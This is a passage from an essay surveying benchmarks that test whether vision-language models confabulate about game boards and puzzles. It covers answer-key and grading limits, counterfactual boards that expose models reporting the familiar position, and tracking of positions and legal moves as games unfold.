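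Even so, a few mistakes in the answer key can't explain why people scored 82% and no model reached 13%. They would matter much more for a future model that scored above 90%, since some of its apparent errors might be correct answers. A program could check the key for the simpler games. The Kingdomino puzzles, for example, involve only one or two tile placements, so a program could try every legal option and confirm the best score.

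The grading adds a smaller uncertainty. GPT-4o converts each reply into a fixed format, and a program then checks whether the result exactly matches the answer key. Peper and colleagues examined 100 conversions and found no mistakes, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

### Right answers from false premises

Exact matching gives one mark for a correct final answer and none for anything else, so a confident falsehood scores the same as an honest "I can't make this out". When Peper and colleagues asked for the number of blue tokens of a certain kind on the Pax Renaissance map, one reply reported one token on each of four named borders, for a total of four. There were only two, so at least two of the four locations were false, and the reply scored zero, as it would have if it had declined to count.

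A model can also earn full marks with a confabulated explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to work out a player's points in Res Arcana before and after the best two actions. Two cards were worth 2 points each, but the model counted 1 point for one and 3 for the other. The errors cancelled out, so its final answer, from 4 points to 6, was correct. Peper and colleagues say the answer matched "just by chance".

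In another case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked which king a queen on a Pax Renaissance card could marry. It admitted that it couldn't clearly read the list of suitors. It then made up the card's location, Hungary, and inferred that she could marry the king of Hungary, which happened to be the right answer. A rulebook example about a similar marriage may have prompted the guess.

Peper and colleagues regard Claude's frequent admissions of uncertainty as a strength that makes its answers easier to interpret and trust. But in the Hungary reply, an honest statement about the blurred list came directly before an invention about the same card, so such admissions don't guarantee that the rest of an answer is reliable. A useful score would record both kinds of statement. LudoBench's published accuracy figures record neither. Peper and colleagues' online leaderboard also ranks models by accuracy, and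 visitors can filter it by game, tier and type of rulebook.

The perception tier still tells us something about confabulation because it asks directly about the position. A model's error rate there is an upper limit on how often it answered with a false claim, and for the nine models together that limit is about 37%. Checking the stored replies would easily separate the false counts from the refusals and unfinished answers.

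The tier can't show what a model asserts while it solves a harder puzzle. Replies to optimisation puzzles averaged about 600 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with about 100 for replies to perception questions. The longer replies contain many more claims about the board, and none of those claims affects the score.

### Reading the board and playing on it

LVLM-Playground comes closer to an exact test of position claims. A program generates a random position, draws it and asks the model to transcribe the whole board as a grid of symbols. For a board with *m* rows and *n* columns, the score is the share of squares on which the model's grid *P* agrees with the true grid *G*:

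accuracy = (number of squares where *P* = *G*) / (*m* × *n*)

Three other tasks use the same games. In one, the model answers multiple-choice questions about the position. In another, it has to name a legal move, which the game program then tries out. In the last, it plays a full game, usually against a search program, and loses automatically after three illegal moves. Wang and colleagues generated 2,000 examples for every task except full games, and had each model play 100 of those.

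Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best reader in five of the six games. Its results show how weakly reading a board and making a legal move can be connected:

| Game | Squares transcribed correctly | Legal moves | Legal moves by random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 98.5% | 87.4% | 34.2% |
| Reversi | 99.2% | 25.5% | 12.7% |
| Sudoku | 91.2% | 72.1% | 21.4% |
| Minesweeper | 74.1% | 30.8% | 42.2% |
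| Gomoku | 74.2% | 50.6% | 50.8% |
| Chess | 55.4% | 13.3% | 1.4% |

In Reversi, players trap the opponent's discs between their own, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one. The model read almost every disc correctly, yet three-quarters of its moves were illegal. A test that scored only moves would not have shown that it could read the board. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern in chess, transcribing 27.1% of the squares correctly but naming a legal move 50.9% of the time, perhaps because some common moves are legal in many positions.

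The transcription task can reveal invented pieces, but its score doesn't separate them from other errors. Putting a rook on an empty square lowers the score by the same amount as overlooking a rook or calling it a bishop. Since the program has both grids, it could count these three errors separately.

A low score can also mean that the model gave no board. GPT-4o scored 1.3% on Gomoku, and Wang and colleagues report that in such tasks it often claimed to be unable to parse images. They reasonably call this a hallucination, since the model does accept images, but the false claim is about the model's abilities rather than the board. Other models returned grids of the wrong size, such as 15 by 16 for a 15-by-15 board, or repeated themselves until they ran out of space. All of these replies lower the score in the same way as a correctly formatted but invented position.

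Some middling scores also look suspicious. GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3 all scored exactly 27.1% on chess, and two models tied at 46.3% on Reversi. These models may have returned the same stock board, such as an opening position, whatever the picture showed. If so, they invented the entire position and, in chess, still scored more than three times the 7.9% expected from random guessing.

VS-Bench also tests how well models read game images separately from how well they play. Its ten games include the cooperative card game Hanabi, a simplified poker with very few cards, the video game Pong and several small grid games. In the perception task, models read 400 labelled screenshots per game. In the prediction task, they forecast another player's next action. They also play the games, and the benchmark rescales their results so that random play scores 0 and near-perfect play scores 100.

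The o3 model led 15 models on all three measures, with 84.9% for perception, 46.6% for prediction (random guessing scores 23.0%) and 31.4 for play. Twenty-six college students averaged 62.7 for play. Only the perception score is of much use for measuring confabulation, since a model can forecast wrongly or play poorly without making any false statement about the board.

VS-Bench contains one kind of question that suits a test of confabulation very well. Hanabi players see their partner's cards but not their own, so the correct transcription of a model's own cards is a question mark. The same applies to the opponent's card in poker. A model that names a hidden card has stated something it could not have seen, and a program can detect this with certainty. However, these errors are hard to see in the published score because each Hanabi screenshot has 117 equally weighted items. Naming one hidden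 card would lower the score by less than one percentage point.

The results list random guessing at 0% for perception in every game, but in the grid games a model can score above that without recognizing any objects. Much of a 5-by-5 board with two players and a few coins is empty, so a model that wrote "empty" in every square would still earn a good part of the marks. A score of 80% on such a board therefore overstates how well the model recognizes the objects.

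### One broken rule at a time

TACIT is the most informative benchmark for identifying which rule a wrong solution breaks. It contains 6,000 puzzles in ten tasks, with very little text in the pictures. In the multiple-choice version, the model sees the puzzle and five solution pictures. One is correct, and each of the others is the correct solution altered to violate exactly one constraint. In a maze, for example, a wrong path may go through a wall, stop and restart elsewhere, end at the wrong exit, or jump between two layers without using a portal.

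If a model kept choosing paths that went through walls but never chose broken ones, a researcher would know which constraint it was overlooking. An ordinary wrong answer is much less informative because it may break several rules at once. Random guessing would score 20%.

In the other version, the model draws its own solution and an image-processing program checks it. For a maze, the program finds the blue path, works out which squares it crosses and confirms that it starts and ends in the right places, stays on open squares and has no gaps. Medeiros reports no scores for models or people on either version of TACIT.

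Some of its checks are less exact than others. Two of the ten tasks compare the model's drawing with a stored picture and require a near-perfect match. In one of these two, the model must draw a three-dimensional shape that fits three flat views, and the harder puzzles deliberately use views that several shapes would fit. A model could draw a valid shape and fail because the stored picture shows a different one.

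The two yes/no tasks, deciding whether two networks have the same structure and whether a tangled loop is really knotted, have another weakness. Medeiros lists only one kind of wrong option for them, the opposite answer. With four wrong options and one right one, the correct picture would be the odd one out, and a model could pick it without looking at the puzzle.

These tasks nevertheless come close to including unsolvable instances. A true knot is a loop that nobody can untangle without cutting it, so answering "knotted" means saying that the puzzle has no solution. But the model only has to choose that answer, not try to untangle the loop, so the test can't show whether it would invent moves for an impossible case. The multiple-choice version of every task also requires the model to pick an answer, and a wrong one gets the same score whether the model was confident or guessing.

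ComplexityWorld requires complete solutions in a structured format. Its 390 tasks cover 39 settings, including Light Up (placing bulbs to illuminate a grid), map colouring and fitting square tiles together so that their edges match. GPT-5.6 Sol had 75.6% of its answers accepted, compared with 39.5% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 32.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 24.4% for MiMo-v2.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 83.0% when it ran inside Codex, an agent program with tools and more computing time.

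The verifier accepts any valid solution, which avoids the problem with stored pictures. Pan and colleagues tested the verifier on 596 deliberately altered answers. It rejected all 301 with a broken format or a wrong name, and 288 of the 295 with a changed decision. The seven it accepted were valid alternative solutions. This is good evidence that the verifier works, although it shares some code with the generator, and a bug in that code could affect both.

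To pass, an answer has to follow the format, name only things that exist in the puzzle and satisfy every constraint. These checks correspond closely to different kinds of error. Breaking the format is only a failure to communicate. Naming a junction missing from the map suggests an invented premise, though the model may have miscopied a label. An answer that uses real junctions but crosses a closed road is a false solution. The program detects each kind of error, but the published score combines them into a single acceptance rate. Every task has a solution because Pan and colleagues expressly chose not to test whether models notice impossible problems.

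### Sudoku, sliding tiles and jigsaws

Sudoku allows a direct test of false claims. *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026) uses ViSudo-PC, a dataset of paired, completed 4-by-4 boards, one valid and one that breaks the rules. The cells contain small pictures of digits, letters, Japanese characters or items of clothing instead of printed numbers. A model that labels an invalid board valid has made a false claim, so the error rate approximates the rate of false claims. But random guessing would score 50%, and the yes/no format has no option for uncertainty.

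*MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026) has models fill in pictured Sudoku puzzles while a solver program gives feedback on their entries. GPT-5.5 solved 21 puzzles when the feedback covered only whether its entries were valid. On average, 44.8% of the squares on its final boards matched the solution. That measure treats empty squares and wrong digits alike, even though only a wrong digit is a false answer.

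*VGRP-Bench* (Ren, Tertikas and colleagues, 2025) uses grid puzzles such as Binairo, in which the player fills a grid with black and white pieces under rules about balance and repetition. It includes questions about single squares, such as what is at row 1, column 2, as well as requests for full solutions. As in LudoBench, a tester can therefore compare how well a model reads the grid with how well it solves the puzzle. The questions are separate, though, so a correct reading in one reply doesn't guarantee a correct reading in the next.

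*GenPuzzle* has 2,005 problems, including 150 nonograms (grids in which numbers beside each row and column determine which squares to fill), 78 small Sudokus, 150 tangrams and 300 problems from 20 board games and similar puzzles. Its checks confirm that every Sudoku and nonogram has just one solution, so it is fair to compare answers to these with a single reference picture. But the models answer with a picture, and they have no natural way to express doubt in a picture of a filled grid.

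Sliding-tile puzzles are common because their difficulty is easy to adjust. *MentisOculi* cuts a photograph into tiles and has models find the moves that restore it. *iVISPAR*, by Mayer, Ballout and colleagues, presents the same kind of puzzle as a 3D image, a flat image or text. *Uni-MMMU* (2025) has models redraw the puzzle after every move. Each drawing is a claim about the current position, so a program could find the exact step at which the model's board first differs from the real one.

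In jigsaws with rectangular pieces, two patches of blue sky may be interchangeable, so the answer key is ambiguous. *JigShape* avoids this by using interlocking pieces that fit in only one arrangement. Across 95,000 puzzles, from 4 by 4 pieces to 16 by 16, models without special training mostly failed, and their scores dropped sharply as the number of pieces grew. The answer key is reliable, but a misplaced piece could be either a confident error or a forced guess.

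Newer models still fail some puzzles that look simple. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested two recent models on interactive mazes in November 2026. They completed 18 of 100 attempts, and neither solved a maze that contained a switch. These failures don't necessarily involve a false statement, because a model can run out of moves without claiming to have escaped.

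### Images, impossible puzzles and false claims together

None of these benchmarks combines images, certified unsolvable puzzles and a separate score for false claims. LVLM-Playground and VS-Bench measure how well models read a position, but they don't ask models to solve impossible ones. TACIT and ViSudo-PC include images for which the right answer is negative, but models only choose between fixed options. ComplexityWorld has a strong verifier but excludes unsolvable puzzles by design. HardcoreLogic includes unsolvable logic puzzles, but it poses them as text.

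Models may rarely abstain unless prompted to. *CREATE* (2026) is a set of picture puzzles in which the player looks for a word that connects three images. Models answered every puzzle, even when their best answer fitted only one image. No rule-based verifier can check such associations, so a weak answer isn't always false. In a game with exact rules, the same habit would produce false solutions that a program could count.

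Small changes to existing software could fill the gap. If the generator in *MentisOculi* swapped two tiles of a finished sliding puzzle before scrambling it, no sequence of legal moves could restore the picture. A tester could mix such puzzles with solvable ones, tell the model that some have no solution, and ask it to transcribe the tiles before answering. The program could then check each transcribed tile and record separately whether the model solved the puzzle, called it impossible, said it had found no solution, or gave moves that don't work.

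## Do models report the board they are shown or the board they expect?

A model shown a nearly normal chessboard may describe a normal one. If a knight is missing from the starting position, the model may still answer "32 pieces", which is correct for almost every starting position in its training data but wrong for the one in the picture. Researchers test for this with counterfactual boards, familiar boards altered in one detail. A program can then check whether an answer matches the picture, the usual board or neither.

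### One piece or one row out of place

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces VLMBias, the main benchmark of this kind. It covers seven subjects: animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. For the 144 chess-piece images, a script drew the starting position of chess or xiangqi (Chinese chess) and either removed one piece or replaced it with another of the same colour. For the 84 game-board images, the script added or removed one row or column of a chess, xiangqi, Sudoku or Go board. Each drawing appears at three sizes, so the images show only 48 different positions and 28 different boards.

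The questions, such as "How many rows are there on this board?", give no hint of a change. Each question also has a second wording that begins with "Count". The model has to reply with a number.

Vo and colleagues first gave five leading models of early 2025 the unaltered images, and all five answered every question correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05% over the seven subjects. The two game subjects came out very differently:

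| Model | Altered pieces: correct | Altered pieces: familiar number | Altered boards: correct | Altered boards: familiar number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.7% | 70.8% | 2.4% | 83.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.0% | 84.7% | 1.8% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.7% | 80.2% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| o3 | 42.7% | 49.7% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| o4-mini | 44.1% | 54.2% | 4.8% | 91.7% |
| Average | 26.3% | 67.9% | 2.3% | 93.5% |

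No model got a single Sudoku or Go board right.

The perfect score on unaltered images shows that the models recognised the games, as intended, but it doesn't show that they can count rows, because a model can remember that a chessboard has eight. Poor counting could therefore explain some of the failures on altered boards.

### Telling expectation from poor counting

To separate the two causes, Vo and colleagues report a bias rate, which is the share of answers equal to the familiar number:

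bias rate = (answers equal to the familiar number) / (all answers)

The familiar number is always wrong for an altered image. If a chessboard has seven rows, a model that counts badly might answer 6, 8 or 9, while a model that reports the usual board will always answer 8. The bias rate was 75.7% across all seven subjects. The familiar number made up about 96% of the wrong answers on the game boards and about 92% on the chess pieces.

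A miscount can also match the familiar number by accident, because each change is so small. The game boards mostly rule this out because some have an extra row or column and others lack one. A model that always counted one too many would give the familiar number only when a row or column was missing. If additions and removals were about equally common, such miscounting would produce the familiar number in roughly half of the errors, far below 96%.

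Counting chess pieces is a less clean test. When one piece is missing, the familiar count of 32 is one higher than the true count, so a model that overcounts by one gives the same answer as a model that reports what it expects. *BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 counts up to five chess pieces very accurately but tends to report slightly too many on fuller boards. Some of its answers of "32" may therefore be counting errors rather than the result of expectation.

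The models also tended to repeat their false answers. Vo and colleagues ran the whole benchmark five times with o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the most common answer to a question came up 93% of the time on average. When asked afterwards how confident they were, the models gave an average of 91%, although only 18% of their answers were correct. Testing for confabulation by repeating a question and checking whether the answers differ would miss most of these errors.

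### Why the familiar answer wins

The proposed explanation is that the language part of these models has learned from a vast amount of text that a chessboard has eight rows. Once the picture looks like a chessboard, "8" becomes a very likely answer, and faint visual evidence of a missing row isn't enough to change it. On this account, a confabulated count requires both strong knowledge of the usual board and a weak reading of the actual one.

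Vo and colleagues tested the first half of this account by masking the background of each image, so that less of the familiar subject remained. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.7% to 35.1%, so the familiar surroundings evidently do prompt the familiar answer. But the share of other wrong answers also rose, from about 7% to about 27%, which supports the second half of the account.

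Masking also simplifies a picture, which makes counting easier. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, avoided this problem by keeping the whole image but making it less familiar. He turned the pictures upside down and reworded the questions to ask about "ITEMs" instead of, say, legs. Across 14 models and four of the VLMBias subjects, the two changes together raised accuracy from 11.6% to 20.7% and cut the bias rate from 76.7% to 58.9%. Every model improved, but accuracy on game boards rose less, from 11.4% to 16.2%, perhaps because a chessboard looks much the same upside down.

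When Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above each picture, the models' average accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised accuracy by just 1.9 points.

Vo and colleagues asked models to count the legs of five-legged and three-legged animals. They first gave each model a labelled example of an ordinary animal and one with an extra leg, and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. With this help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, so it could often count the legs once it stopped assuming the usual number. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy reached only 8.3%.

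Some evidence also comes from inside a model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the image-reading part of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The classifier told four-legged animals from five-legged ones 95% of the time. The full model scored 50%, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. They conclude that the image-reading part detects the change and the language part overrides it.

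That conclusion may be too strong. An image generator had added the fifth leg, so the classifier may have detected traces of the editing as well as the leg itself. The same test with plain rectangles avoids that problem, and the model has no familiar answer to expect. The classifier was right 99% of the time on that test, and the full model only 66%. The model evidently fails to use some of what its image part detects even when it has no expectation about the answer. Nobody has shown that a finding about legs in one small model holds for chessboards in large ones.

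Expectations can also come from the picture itself. For the patterned grids, Vo and colleagues drew a new design in which the number of dots or strokes in each cell follows a regular pattern, then changed one cell. No model could have memorised the design, but 43% of the answers about the changed cell fitted the surrounding pattern, and only 22% were correct. Models could make a similar error in any game with a repetitive layout, such as chess when one pawn is missing from a row.

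### Pieces off the board

In *BYO-Eval*, Arnould and colleagues render chess and poker scenes in 3D and change one feature at a time while keeping the rest constant. In one test, the model has to say where a single piece is on a four-by-four board, which is much smaller than usual.

LLaMA-4-Scout, an open model from 2025, consistently gave rows and columns that do not exist on a board of that size. Arnould and colleagues think it was probably answering for a standard 8-by-8 chessboard. Such an answer is an especially clear invented premise, because a program can reject "row 6" on a board with four rows without checking where the piece stands.

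Their explanation is plausible but could be tested more directly. If the model mentally stretched the small board to eight squares per side, its coordinates should be about twice the true ones, whereas its errors should be more scattered if it was just bad at locating pieces. Repeating the comparison on boards with five, six and seven squares per side would show whether its answers still fit a board with eight.

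### The same board under a different rule

A model can also invent a premise about the rules. Alam's benchmark, VLM-Fix, isolates this case by keeping the board the same and reversing who wins. It uses finished games of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi and Dots and Boxes (in which players claim squares on a grid), with 300 positions from each and no draws. In Reversi, for example, the player with more pieces normally wins, but the prompt can state a reversed rule under which the player with fewer pieces wins. The model must name the winner or the loser.

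When they had to answer immediately, fourteen models averaged 67.1% under the standard rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones. Guessing would score 50%. The pictures were identical, so misreading the board can't explain the gap.

Some scores under reversed rules were well below chance. Molmo2-4B, a small open model, was right about 65% of the time in ordinary Reversi but only 22% in reversed Reversi. With two possible answers, a confused model would still be right about half the time, but this one mostly named the player who would have won under the usual rule.

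Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with two meaningless words, KAP and POM. For example, the models were told that the player with fewer pieces is KAP, and were asked who that was. The gap between the two rules shrank from 14.6 points to 2.3. When the models were also told that KAP meant a favourable outcome, the gap grew to 12.7 points. So the models could often apply a rule about having fewer pieces, but had trouble when that rule defined winning.

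A gap of 10.6 points remained even when Alam supplied the boards as text instead of pictures. The effect also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better under the reversed rules. Both it and GPT-5.2 scored at least 95% in every game under either rule when allowed to reason step by step.

VLM-Fix is also limited as a test of confabulation, because a one-word reply that names the wrong winner doesn't reveal the premise behind it. A tester could also ask the model to state the winning rule. If the model answered "The player with more pieces wins" when the prompt gave a different rule, a program could detect the false claim.

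### Are altered boards just trick images?

One could object that these tests penalize a sensible habit. Nearly every chessboard has eight rows, so a model that assumes eight will nearly always be right. People also overlook small changes to familiar things, and someone who asks how many rows a chessboard has may want the standard number.

Some earlier tests put a false suggestion in the question, so a model might err by deferring to the user. VLMBias avoids this by asking only for a count. The instruction to rely only on the visible image should also have removed any doubt about what the user wanted, but it barely helped.

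Vo and colleagues also tested 78 people, though only on animal legs. Participants saw each picture for a fixed time between 0.2 and 2 seconds. On altered animals, those who had 0.2 seconds were right 50% of the time, and those who had 2 seconds, 93.75%. The five models averaged 2.1% on animal legs. The participants' accuracy is good evidence that the animal pictures are fair. The results also show that people in a hurry report what they expect, with a bias rate of 34% among those who had 0.2 seconds.

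The study doesn't show that people find the altered boards easy. Counting the lines on a Go board that has 18 or 20 instead of 19 takes much longer than two seconds, and a player who assumed the board was standard might never count them. Most people could presumably do it if they had enough time and could point to each line, but confirming this would require testing people on the 28 boards.

A small model provides indirect evidence that the boards are readable. Molmo-7B-D, an open model trained to point at objects in pictures, answered 60.7% of the game-board questions correctly, while the five much larger models averaged 2.3%. It scored slightly lower, 55.4%, when it used pointing, so that ability doesn't fully explain its lead over the larger models.

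Prior knowledge may even hurt performance here. Among ordinary open models, the larger version of Qwen2.5-VL had a bias rate of 68%, against 53% for the smaller one, and Pixtral showed a similar difference. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, but both differences are in the direction the proposed mechanism predicts.

The objection does limit what the scores mean, because a bias rate of 93.5% on altered boards does not measure how often models misdescribe boards in ordinary use, where the familiar answer is usually true. But games often depart from the standard picture. Beginners play Go on 9×9 or 13×13 boards, tic-tac-toe has a variant in which three in a row loses, and almost every chess position after the first few moves is one the model has never seen. In these cases, a model that answers from memory gives a false answer as confidently as it does on the altered boards.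 Answering from memory may also explain the suspiciously identical chess scores in LVLM-Playground.

### Newer models

Models have quickly become better at counting pieces. GPT-5, from August 2025, got 84.7% of the altered chess and xiangqi positions right, about twice the score of o4-mini a few months earlier. Its much lower reported score on altered boards, 18.15%, is doubtful. The results table gives GPT-5 the same score for patterned grids, and Grok-4 also has identical scores for these two subjects, which suggests a copying error. Also, 18.15% of the 168 questions about boards is not a whole number.

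Alam's results for slightly newer models show less progress. Across animals, logos, flags and game boards, GPT-5.2 was right 20.2% of the time and gave the familiar answer 76.8% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 6.9% and 92.3%. These averages exclude chess pieces, on which GPT-5 had done so well. Alam also limited the length of replies, which left the models little room to reason. Turning the pictures upside down and rewording the questions raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 32.0%.

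None of these models is from the second half of 2026. The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test that does not focus on games or altered images. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text and some with pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related variants, and 18 models answered them.

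The top five models got 96–98% of single attempts right. When all four variants in a family had to be right, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Much of this drop would occur even if errors were independent, since a model that was right 97% of the time on each question would get all four right about 89% of the time. The drop still matters to users because a game involves many readings of a board, and one false reading can spoil everything that follows. These models also got at least one variant right in every family, so they seem to have the necessary skills but don't apply them every time.

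Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also report that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. The models probably look worse here than they would on a random set of easy tasks, because each family of questions was based on one that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed. But the text questions were selected the same way, so the selection doesn't obviously explain why pictures account for so many of the errors.

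A perceptual failure need not come from expectation. A model that miscounts steaming mugs may have missed one. To find out how often late-2026 models still report the usual board, a tester would have to show them counterfactual boards and record the bias rate as well as accuracy. This would take little work, since a short script can draw the images. The script should alter different details from those altered in VLMBias, which has been public since 2025 and may be in the newer models' training data.

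## Do a model's claims stay true as a game unfolds?

A claim about a chess position can be true on one move and false on the next. If White's rook leaves d4, the square is empty, pieces the rook guarded may lose a defender, and a piece behind it may now attack Black's king. A model that read the first position correctly still has to work out these changes, or its later claims will describe the old position.

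*HalluWorld*, which Liu and colleagues built on their formal definition of hallucination, tests this directly. It presents its boards as text, so the results show how well models keep track of a game, not how well they interpret images. For chess, the model receives a grid of letters and dots. For the gridworlds, in which an agent walks through rooms with keys, gates, fire and rising water, it receives a list of objects, a similar grid, or both.

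### Five kinds of question

The benchmark has 839 gridworld questions, spread over 33 levels, and 350 chess questions, made by asking seven types of question about 50 positions each. Liu and colleagues sort them by what the model has to do:

| Kind | What the model has to do | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Read the current position | Is the black pawn on d6 hanging (under attack with no defender)? |
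| Memory | Keep track of past events | After a list of moves, with no board: how many black pieces did White capture? |
| Causal prediction | Work out what a possible move would change | If White plays a1 to c1 and Black plays b7 to a6, how many white pieces lose all their defenders? |
| Uncertainty | Recognise that the evidence doesn't settle the answer | None |
| Compound | Combine several of these skills | After a list of more than 40 moves, with no board: name one legal move. |

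Even the perception questions require more than looking up a square. Some ask whether White can capture a certain piece, and the cases where the answer is "no" preferentially use captures that look possible but would expose White's king. In the published example of a compound question, White's only legal moves after 54 moves by each side are five king moves, so a model that had lost track of the king would almost certainly name an illegal move. To test uncertainty, one gridworld has four sealed rooms that the agent never enters and knows about only from a notice.

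For questions that show a board, the program first plays 14 random legal moves, which takes the position well away from known games. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible sequences, and the resulting position is almost certainly new.

In a second round, the prompt also includes the false position string, which is the one-line record of the position with two pieces swapped. A model that relies on this string will make mistakes about those two pieces and whatever they attack or defend.

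### Chess is nearly solved, for some models

GPT-5.5 with reasoning gave a wrong answer to 0.3% of the chess questions, which is about one question in the whole set. Other models did much worse, and in different places:

| Error rate | Perception | Causal | Memory | Compound | All | All, with false string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
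| o3 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 22.7% | 48.0% | 2.1% | 6.0% | 24.7% | 25.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.7% | 34.0% | 54.2% | 86.0% | 44.5% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o | 51.3% | 53.0% | 91.7% | 90.0% | 62.9% | 57.8% |

The perception questions all have yes/no answers, and GPT-4o did no better on them than random guessing. GPT-5.5 was wrong 48.3% of the time with reasoning switched off.

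Claude Opus 4.6 had the strangest results. It could follow a game for dozens of moves without a board, yet it got almost half of the one- and two-move predictions wrong. The causal questions come in only two types, one about check and one about lost defenders, so a model that nearly always got one type right and the other wrong would also score about 50%. If that happened here, Claude may have counted defenders differently from the program, for example by leaving out the king. Error rates for each type would show whether its mistakes were concentrated in one of them.

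The false string raised the best models' error rates on causal questions, from 1% to 9% for GPT-5.5 and from 2% to 11% for o3. But it helped several weaker models with the compound question, where GPT-4o's error rate fell from 90% to 46%. This is probably because that question normally comes without a board, so even a string with two pieces in the wrong place shows roughly where the pieces are.

### Unfamiliar rules cause more errors

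In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 with reasoning was wrong 5.0% of the time overall but 25.3% of the time on causal questions. Its error rate was below 0.5% on perception and uncertainty. Every model was wrong on at least 19.7% of causal questions, and general ability seems to matter little for these questions. GPT-5.4-mini made four times as many errors as GPT-5.5 overall but slightly fewer on causal questions (22.2%).

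One plausible explanation for the contrast with chess is that models have read the rules of chess many times, while each gridworld has its own rules. For example, two levels have the same layout, but in one a gate stays open once the agent has triggered it, and in the other it locks again when the agent takes the key away. Some versions state the rule on a notice, and others leave the model to infer it. If the model's observations fit both rules, a wrong answer is closer to a reasonable guess than to a confabulation, but it still counts as a hallucination.

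This excuse applies less to other causal levels. In one, water advances one row per step, and the model has to predict which tiles the water will have covered by a certain time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors, while o3 was wrong 43.3% of the time.

Some memory levels directly test whether models update claims that have gone out of date. A river carries objects east at a fixed speed, and a notice shows where they were at the start. To say where they are now, the model has to add the distance they have drifted. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 10.0% after six steps to 22.9% after nine. Liu and colleagues found that models often repeated the positions from the notice instead of calculating the new ones.

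They report this as a general pattern, in which models trust written notices over what they have observed. The results for one of the gate levels are more mixed:

| Error rate | No notice | True notice | False notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 18.8% | 13.7% | 31.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.4% | 42.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 35.7% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 36.3% | 37.5% | 25.0% |

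Of these four, only o3 improved with a true notice and got worse with a false one, as one would expect of a model that believes notices. The two Claude models did worse with either, so the presence of a notice seems to have distracted them. GPT-5.5 did best when the notice was false. Across all 15 models and settings, the false notice raised the error rate in eight cases and lowered it in seven. The level with the false notice also includes a correct annotation, which may have helped some models. So models often defer to written claims, but not consistently.

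All of these questions are asked afterward, when the model is given a record of what happened. Liu and colleagues also asked questions during the game, with each action and its result arriving as a new turn in the conversation. Five of the 12 models made significantly fewer errors this way than when they saw the same states without the surrounding play, and none made significantly more. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 40.7% to 27.4%. GPT-5.4-mini had generated every route in advance, so the benefit must come from receiving events step by step rather than from choosing the actions.

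### Illegal moves as a second measure

Full games provide another measure, because a program can check every move. When a prompt asks for a legal move, an illegal one is a false solution. The cause is hard to infer from the move alone, because the model may have forgotten where a piece was, misapplied a rule or written the wrong square.

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as o1 and GPT-4o on tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess, all played as text. The models made few illegal moves in the simpler games but more in chess, even though the prompts listed the legal moves.

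In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much such a list helps. They gave models 1,000 positions from games between models, again as text, and asked for a move. In the hardest version, the model saw only the moves played so far and had to reconstruct the board.

| Legal moves | Position and list of legal moves | Position only | Past moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 86.9% |
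| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 68.4% | 77.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 reconstructed the board from the list of moves, but often incorrectly, especially in long games. GPT-4.1 mostly skipped this step and guessed a plausible continuation from the last move. Its guesses were legal about as often as the moves it chose when given the full position.

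DeepSeek-R1 also did far better on direct questions than in play. In a separate test, it correctly named the piece on every square it was asked about, and 99.2% of the moves it listed for those pieces were legal. But when it had to choose its own move, 17.5% of its choices were illegal. A test that asked only about single pieces would have overestimated how reliably it could play.

Newer models are much better. The compound question in *HalluWorld* in effect tests for illegal moves, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning made no errors in 50 attempts. With so few attempts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. GPT-5.4 named two illegal moves, Claude Opus 4.6 named three, and Kimi K2.6 named 43.

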